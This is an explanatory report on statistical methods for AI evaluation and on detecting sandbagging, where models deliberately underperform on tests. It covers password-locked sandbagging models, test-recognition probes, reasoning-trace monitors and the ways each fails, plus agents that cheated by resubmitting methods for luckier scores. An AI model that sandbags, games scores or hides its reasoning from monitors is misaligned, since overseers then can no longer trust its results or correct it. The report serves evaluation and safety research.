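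An evaluator needs about 510 questions for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within five points, if nothing has really changed and 15% of the answers differ by chance. Equivalence within two points takes about 3,200. If the score has really fallen by two points, showing that the fall is smaller than five points takes about 1,030.

The evaluator should choose the margin before seeing the results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of five points because this was far smaller than the differences that would affect a choice of model, and repeated the test with three and seven. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest margin its data support, which avoids an arbitrary choice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* also reports such margins but cautions that they show only how large an effect the data rule out. If the margin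 is too wide to be useful, the result is inconclusive.

In alignment monitoring, the margin should depend on the size of the change in the alignment score that needs explaining. If each lost capability point lowers the alignment score by *β* points, an unnoticed loss of *m* capability points could explain up to *βm* points of the drop. With *β* = 0.8 and a margin of five, an unnoticed loss could explain up to four points. That would be tolerable in the running example, where the score fell by 12, but a four-point drop could be due entirely to either lost capability or changed behaviour.

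A fixed cut-off on the measured change doesn't solve the problem. EMERGE's five-point flag would catch a true loss of five points only about half the time, since chance is about as likely to make the measured loss smaller as larger. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) makes a related criticism of an index that companies use to detect changes in their data. The index's usual cut-offs ignore sample size, so the rate of false alarms depends on how much data a company has.

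Small losses can also add up. If each of ten updates lowers the score by one point, every version would count as equivalent to the one before it under a two-point margin, but the model would have lost ten points in total. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* gives the same warning about small effects that accumulate over repeated rounds. Evaluators should therefore compare each version with a fixed early version as well as with the previous one.

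### Dividing the budget between alignment and capability

When both scores fall, the evaluator wants to estimate the change in alignment after subtracting the effect of lost capability, Δ*A* − *β*Δ*C*. Errors in either score make this estimate less precise. If *n*_A and *n*_C are the numbers of alignment and capability items, and σ_A and σ_C are the spreads (standard deviations) of the changes on single items, then

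variance of the estimate = σ_A² / *n*_A + *β*²σ_C² / *n*_C

Let *c*_A and *c*_C be the costs per item. At the best split, spending a little more on either test would reduce the variance by the same amount, because otherwise it would pay to move money from one to the other. This requires

σ_A² / (*c*_A *n*_A²) = *β*²σ_C² / (*c*_C *n*_C²)

and therefore

*n*_C / *n*_A = *β* × (σ_C / σ_A) × √(*c*_A / *c*_C)

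Capability deserves more items when it has a strong effect on the alignment score, when its results are noisy, and when its items are cheap. They often are cheap, since they seldom need a judge model. With equal spreads, the formula gives:

| *β* | Cost of a capability item | Capability share of items | Capability share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Same as an alignment item | 17% | 17% |
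| 0.8 | Same as an alignment item | 44% | 44% |
| 0.8 | A quarter of an alignment item | 62% | 29% |

If *β* is negative, as when lost knowledge makes a model look safer, its size is what counts.

The split does not need to be exact. With 2,000 items of equal cost, *β* = 0.8 and 15% of answers changing on each test, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.6 points at the best split, and it is practically the same if the capability test gets anywhere between 30% and 60% of the items. It rises to 2.4 points if the capability test gets only 10%. An evaluator with no good estimate of *β* would do reasonably well by giving the capability test about a third of the items.

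A wrong value of *β* can shift the estimate by several points, and adding items won't correct it. An evaluator who assumed that *β* was close to zero would include almost no capability items and would be unlikely to discover the mistake. It is safer to start with enough capability items to detect a loss that would matter, then use the formula to allocate the rest of the budget.

The formula also assumes that the two tests use different questions. In the running example, the capability test can repeat the alignment questions without the pressure, so both tests have the same number of items and part of their chance error cancels.

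The estimate of 460 questions is also for a single capability score, while an evaluator may want to know which skill has declined. Testing ten skills with 460 questions each would take 4,600 questions. Ten separate tests at the 5% level also have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm if nothing has changed. Testing each skill at the 0.5% level lowers that chance to about 5%, but raises the number of questions per skill from 460 to about 785.

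### Testing one version after another

False alarms accumulate over time in the same way. If an evaluator tests 20 versions at the 5% level and none has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. If the number of tests is known in advance, the evaluator can divide the 5% between them. With 20 tests, each would use the 0.25% level and need about 880 paired questions instead of 460.

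Repeating a capability test until it gives the desired result makes a false pass more likely. Suppose a version has lost ability but still has a 20% chance of passing. In five attempts, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by automated researchers, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier alignment score. One agent described the score as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Evaluators should decide in advance how many times they will run a test, and count every run.

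Sequential tests, which update the evidence after every answer, suit cases where results keep arriving, as with planted tasks in live use. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of fresh questions right and the evaluator wants to know if this has fallen to 75%. A wrong answer is 0.25/0.20 = 1.25 times as likely after such a fall as before it, so it adds the natural logarithm of 1.25, or 0.223, to a running total. A right answer is slightly less likely after the fall, so it subtracts 0.065. The total never goes below zero, so a long good period can't offset a later decline. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches a set limit.

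With a limit of 5, a standard approximation gives a false alarm rate of about one per 20,000 answers and an average detection time of about 550 answers after the fall. A higher limit would make false alarms rarer and detection slower. The calculation allows for continuous checking, so the evaluator can look at the total at any time.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, compared three monitors that look for changes in this or a similar way. They monitored a safety classifier, which marks text as safe or unsafe, rather than a model's capability, but the statistical problem is much the same. They fed the classifier simulated traffic and gradually mixed in a new kind of harmful material until it made up 30% of the items. They ran 100 streams like this and 90 with no harmful material added, and set each monitor to allow false alarms in up to 30% of streams.

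Their own monitor uses a probe to estimate when the classifier is wrong and applies a sequential test to the number of likely errors. The second monitor, score-KS, compares the distribution of the classifier's recent scores with that of scores from an earlier period. The third, ATC, applies the sequential test to the number of items the classifier labels with low confidence.

| Monitor | Harmful streams detected | Typical share of harmful material at the alarm | False alarms in 90 streams |
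|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and Topcu's | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 |
| Score-KS | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 |
| ATC | Not reported | Not reported | 90 |

Sandoval and Topcu's monitor typically raised the alarm about 1,200 items earlier than score-KS. A team that has to investigate every alarm might still prefer score-KS, which raised no false alarms. The comparison covers one classifier and simulated changes, and the 90 harmless streams all reused the same traffic, so the false alarm rates are uncertain.

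ATC failed because of a small error in its baseline. The share of low-confidence items was 6.1% in the traffic used to set the baseline and 7.3% in the harmless traffic that followed. A sequential test adds up small differences, so a slightly wrong baseline has the same effect as a real change. A capability score from 1,000 questions can easily be off by a point or two, and an evaluator who used it as an exact baseline could expect the same problem.

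Updating the baseline too readily lets changes go unnoticed. In another experiment, Sandoval and Topcu introduced several kinds of harmful material one after another. After each alarm, they repaired the system and made the resulting mixture the new baseline. In two of the five sequences, the monitor eventually missed a new kind of material altogether, because the baseline already contained so much harmful material that the addition hardly changed the counts.

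An alarm still needs a follow-up test large enough to be conclusive. Sandoval and Topcu checked each repair on 300 labelled items, and in one case the system had to catch at least 76.05% of the unsafe ones. It caught 74.5% and failed, but the set contained only 47 unsafe items, and the system would have passed if it had caught one more. On a larger set of 2,820 items, it caught 78.4% and passed. Even then, the 95% interval ran from 74.8% to 81.5%, so the system's true rate could still have been below the requirement.

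## When a model may underperform on purpose

A larger capability set gives a more precise score, but the score reflects the model's ability only if the model performs as well as it can. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". If a model sandbags, a change in disposition can lower the capability score too, which undermines the fourth premise of the argument for a capability set, that evaluators can measure capability separately.

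The running example shows how this could mislead an evaluator. In one of the original cases, a model that had forgotten 135 of its 900 answers, and kept eight in nine of the rest under pressure, scored 680. A model that had forgotten nothing but deliberately got those 135 questions wrong, whether or not a user insisted on a wrong answer, would also score 765 when asked neutrally and 680 under pressure. Its capability score would fall by 13.5 points. If each of those points lowers the alignment score by 8/9 of a point, the adjustment for lost capability would remove the whole 12-point drop in alignment.

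If a model underperformed on purpose in a held-out capability test, the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it had lost knowledge and that its behaviour had not changed, which is the more reassuring explanation. The developer would then train the model on facts it had already learned, and nobody would investigate the change in its behaviour.

Most worries about sandbagging are about tests of dangerous abilities, because a high score on these can lead to extra safeguards or delay a release. A model has less obvious reason to underperform on an ordinary capability set, such as trivia questions. But a low score there can make a low alignment score look like lost ability rather than changed behaviour, so evaluators can't assume that models will always perform as well as they can on these sets.

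### What models have done so far

Researchers have induced selective underperformance in a range of models. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes another study in which a model did worse when a high score would have prevented its deployment, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

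More capable models seem to be better at underperforming on purpose, or sandbagging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a study that measured models' ordinary MMLU scores and then asked the models to reach particular levels of accuracy. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to sandbagging. This is partly because a model that ignores instructions will also ignore an instruction to do badly.

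In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could sandbag, or underperform on purpose, without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. These findings are compatible because a model can be capable of sandbagging undetected without being inclined to break restrictions.

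There is much less evidence that models sandbag on their own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the monitor found no case in which a model reasoned about underperforming on purpose, though in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. AISI accepts that models may have sandbagged in ways its monitor can't detect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

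### Recognising a test

A model that underperforms only in tests must be able to recognise them. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for this ability in the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. They built a probe that distinguished test prompts from real-use prompts with an AUROC of 0.816. This is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen real-use one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A classifier that used only prompt length reached 0.584.

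The probe classified most prompts in three of four deception datasets as tests, including 94% of those in a dataset about sandbagging. It also tended to misclassify ordinary users' mathematics questions as tests when they resembled benchmark problems. A capability set of exam-style questions is therefore probably easy for a model to recognise as a test.

This doesn't show that the model uses the distinction when it decides how to answer. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues induced the model to underperform and then tried to undo the effect. Changing its activity along the directions their probes had found recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Adding a note to the prompt suggesting the model was in real use recovered 83%.

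### Scores below chance

Psychologists have a method for detecting people who pretend to have lost an ability. As *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains, someone who can't answer a multiple-choice test has to guess and will score at about chance. Someone who scores well below chance must know many of the right answers and be avoiding them.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions with four options each and gets 20 right, or 10%. Guessing would give 25% on average, with a standard error of

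√(0.25 × 0.75 / 200) = 0.0306

or about 3.06 percentage points. The score is 15 points below chance, which is 4.9 standard errors. A model that was only guessing would score this low less than once in a million tests. Nguyen and colleagues' model fell from 58.6% to 15.6% on 1,000 questions from WMDP, which also have four options. That is nearly seven standard errors below chance.

The method catches only extreme sandbagging. Let *k* be the share of questions that a model knows and *s* the share of those that it deliberately gets wrong, and assume that it guesses on the rest. With four options,

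score = *k*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *k*) / 4

On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer has an expected score below 25% only if it deliberately misses more than three quarters of the questions it can answer, however many that is. A model that knows 90% of the answers and deliberately misses a third of those would score 62.5% on average instead of 92.5%, which looks like an ordinary loss of ability.

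A model can score below chance without underperforming on purpose. Wrong options often reflect common misconceptions, and a model that has learned those misconceptions will choose the wrong options consistently. Mistakes in the answer key can also push a score below chance. An evaluator should check for both before concluding that a model is sandbagging.

*Below-Chance Blindness* found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions rather than avoid the right answers. On a four-option test with the right answers evenly spread, a model that always chooses the third option will score 25%, the same as guessing. *Option-Order Randomisation* suggests looking at which positions a model chooses as well as its accuracy. Shuffling the options helps, because a preference for a position will persist when the answers move. But a weak model could also have such a preference,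 and a sophisticated one could imitate the accuracy and choices of an honest model.

### Gaps between similar tasks

A model that sandbags selectively may succeed on difficult programming tasks but fail easy ones that need the same skills. An evaluator can look for these gaps, or give the model the same task in two settings. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test in which a model answers data-analysis questions with and without a warning that a high score will lead to the removal of a dangerous ability. If the model does well without the warning and badly with it, lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

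The comparison works only if the model tries in at least one of the settings. *Propensities Please* notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is defined relative to the model's capability, which may be unknown. It could help to compare openly tested tasks with tasks planted among ordinary requests, which the model is less likely to recognise as a test. A large gap in performance would need explaining, though differences in wording or serving software might be the cause.

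### The auditing games

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of detection methods so far, a contest between two teams of researchers. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. To check that these two still had the ability, the researchers required each to score at least ten points higher with the password on at least one task. The other three models were harmless, though two of them had odd habits intended to arouse suspicion. A blue team of three or four people, who didn't know which models were which, had to identify the sandbaggers.

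In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, it had another 80 and could train the models. To win, it had to give each sandbagger a probability of at least 90% and each harmless model no more than 50%:

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
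| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The team classified only one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It raised false alarms on all three harmless models at first, and on two of them even after training. Its first report recommended deploying only Cedar. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the team probably exaggerated its probabilities. It had done better in an earlier trial with simpler models, when it caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms on the three harmless models.

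Cedar went undetected because its wrong answers looked like those of a weaker model, so its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. Yew was a weaker model, but it looked large, so the blue team expected more from it and interpreted its ordinary failures as deliberate. An evaluator who monitors successive versions can use the previous version to judge what to expect, a comparison the blue team wasn't allowed to make. That comparison would show only that performance had fallen, and the evaluator would still need to find out why.

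The games largely left out the problem of telling sandbagging from real loss of ability. Taylor and colleagues required harmless models to score no more than five points below the originals, because they had no reliable way to verify that a model had lost an ability. Baobab and Maple lost about ten points on the hacking tasks after fine-tuning, so the red team left those tasks out for both models. In monitoring, an evaluator has to judge cases like these.

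### Brief training and added noise

In the second phase, the blue team trained models on a single correct solution to a task and then tested them on other tasks of the same kind. This restored Cedar's full performance. The team ran out of time before it could try the method on Oak's hacking tasks. In a later test, the training raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The password had raised it by only 13, so this gain greatly overstated how much Oak had been holding back.

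Harmless models can also improve with training. Baobab gained ten points on GPQA Diamond, and so did a trusted comparison model on some reasoning tasks. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that training reliably eliminated sandbagging in the games but was less reliable for detecting it.

For a capability set, it may be enough to eliminate deliberate underperformance without confirming that it occurred. An evaluator who briefly trains both versions of the model before comparing them won't count withheld answers as lost knowledge. But recovering answers this way isn't by itself evidence that the model was withholding them, because the same training can also restore answers it had become unable to retrieve.

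Another method is to add random noise to the weights. Noise usually makes a model worse, but it can also disrupt whatever causes the underperformance. After the games, Taylor and colleagues divided each model's best accuracy at any noise level by its accuracy without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it was performing well. The difference is small, and choosing the best of several scores tends to raise the ratio even when the noise doesn't help.

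The probes gave a useful warning about Cedar, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites further evidence that probes behave differently across models and have trouble generalising across kinds of deception.

All these results come from a small experiment. Both sandbaggers were fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B, and their underperformance was a trained reflex. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model with its own reasons for sandbagging might be easier to catch, because it would have to think about when to underperform, or harder to catch, because it might adapt to resist the evaluator's methods.

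### Reading the reasoning trace

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a plan to fail may appear there. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, built a dataset called MALT to test how well other models can detect such cases. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks, most of them harmless or presumed harmless. METR found no severe case of unprompted sandbagging, so the explicit examples come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was instructed to sandbag. Another model then edited the reasoning to remove references to those instructions.

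Each monitor read a transcript and rated how suspicious it was from 0 to 10. The best reached an AUROC of 0.91 for sandbagging and 0.96 for reward hacking. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of harmless transcripts, the best monitor caught 78% of the sandbagging ones. METR estimates that its staff could review about that many false alarms during a typical evaluation.

Most alarms will still be false if sandbagging is rare. If 100 out of 10,000 transcripts contained it, the monitor would flag 78 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 14% of its alarms would be correct. A person would have to check all 573 flagged transcripts, and the monitor would still miss 22 cases of sandbagging.

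Hiding the reasoning from the monitors made them noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. Reward hacking usually shows in the code a model writes, whereas a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. METR also warns that its examples in MALT are often obvious, and that good results on them are not enough to show that a monitor would catch real sandbagging. AISI found that monitors reading a model's outputs and reasoning became less accurate as tasks got harder, partly because models make honest mistakes more often on difficult tasks.

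Anthropic uses a similar check before releasing models. For Claude Opus 4.6, it had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. For Claude Mythos Preview, the sample was 403 transcripts from the final model and 597 from a copy trained to be helpful without refusing. *Sandbagging*, an unofficial summary of the assessment, explains that Anthropic used this copy for biological tasks because the ordinary model was more likely to refuse them and so score lower.

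According to thezvi, Anthropic claims only that a sandbagging model would probably mention it in its reasoning at least once. The blogger doubts that this will remain true and expects it to fail just when the danger is greatest. OpenAI's findings on Astra give some support to that doubt. Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI concludes that evaluators need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

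### "No sandbagging on checkable tasks"

The success of brief training in the auditing games fits the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis. The hypothesis is that if a model can do a task and people can check whether it has done it, then, with rare exceptions, developers can get the model to do the task using training techniques they already have. It doesn't cover models that are far beyond human ability, and Carlsmith is unsure whether it is true.

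The main argument for using training to recover a deliberately hidden ability is that the knowledge is already in the network. Training only has to bring it out, and a check on the model's outputs identifies which ones to reward. Resistance would probably be difficult, because training changes the weights that produce it.

However, checking a task can be much easier than doing it. Anyone can see whether a hacker has made a certain picture appear on a locked computer, even if they couldn't have broken in themselves. If the model fails at every attempt, reinforcement learning has no success to reward. When people can do the task themselves, they can train the model to imitate correct solutions. This is usually possible for capability tasks with stored answers, because the evaluator already has the answers to train on.

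One reply to the worry about tasks that nobody can demonstrate is that a sandbagging model would need to know which tasks those are. If it fails at something people can in fact do, they can train it on demonstrations, which might change the motives it was trying to protect. A cautious model might therefore try its best on nearly everything. But this reply assumes the model is uncertain about what people know, and sometimes it wouldn't be. For example, a model with a secret passphrase for cooperating with copies of itself could be confident that people didn't know the phrase, even if they might be able to recognise it by its effects.

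Critics have also asked what it means for a model to be able to do a task. If it means that the model can do the task after brief training, much as in the Codex definition, the hypothesis is true by definition. One suggestion is to use two budgets, so that the hypothesis could be false. A model would count as capable if it could learn the task from at most 1,000 good demonstrations, even if nobody has them. Evaluators could then spend much more, perhaps 1% of the cost of pre-training, to get the model to do the task using the data they do have.

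Testing many abilities this way would take a lot of compute. At 1% of the pre-training compute per ability, testing 1,000 abilities would take ten times as much compute as pre-training. Attempts that use less compute will sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, such as poor training settings, and the evaluator could mistake these failures for inability or sandbagging.

One possible shortcut is to train the model thoroughly on about ten abilities chosen at random, in the hope that it learns to try its best on everything. The auditing games give mixed evidence on whether this works. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score on the hacking tasks by 17 points, but training Oak on other kinds of task hardly improved its hacking, the only ability it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues add that a model might perform well whenever it suspects it is in training and keep sandbagging elsewhere.

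Even if the hypothesis is true, it concerns what training could bring out, and many assessments rely on prompting alone. *Below-Chance Blindness* warns that rules based on capability tests may systematically underestimate models that can underperform strategically. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* suggests that current alignment and evaluation methods may inadvertently make it easier for models to hide what they can do. This claim seems less well supported because its evidence comes from models that were asked to score lower. The first warning is harder to dismiss, particularly for outside evaluators. As AISI notes, they often lack the access needed to train a model, so they can't use the method that worked best in the games.
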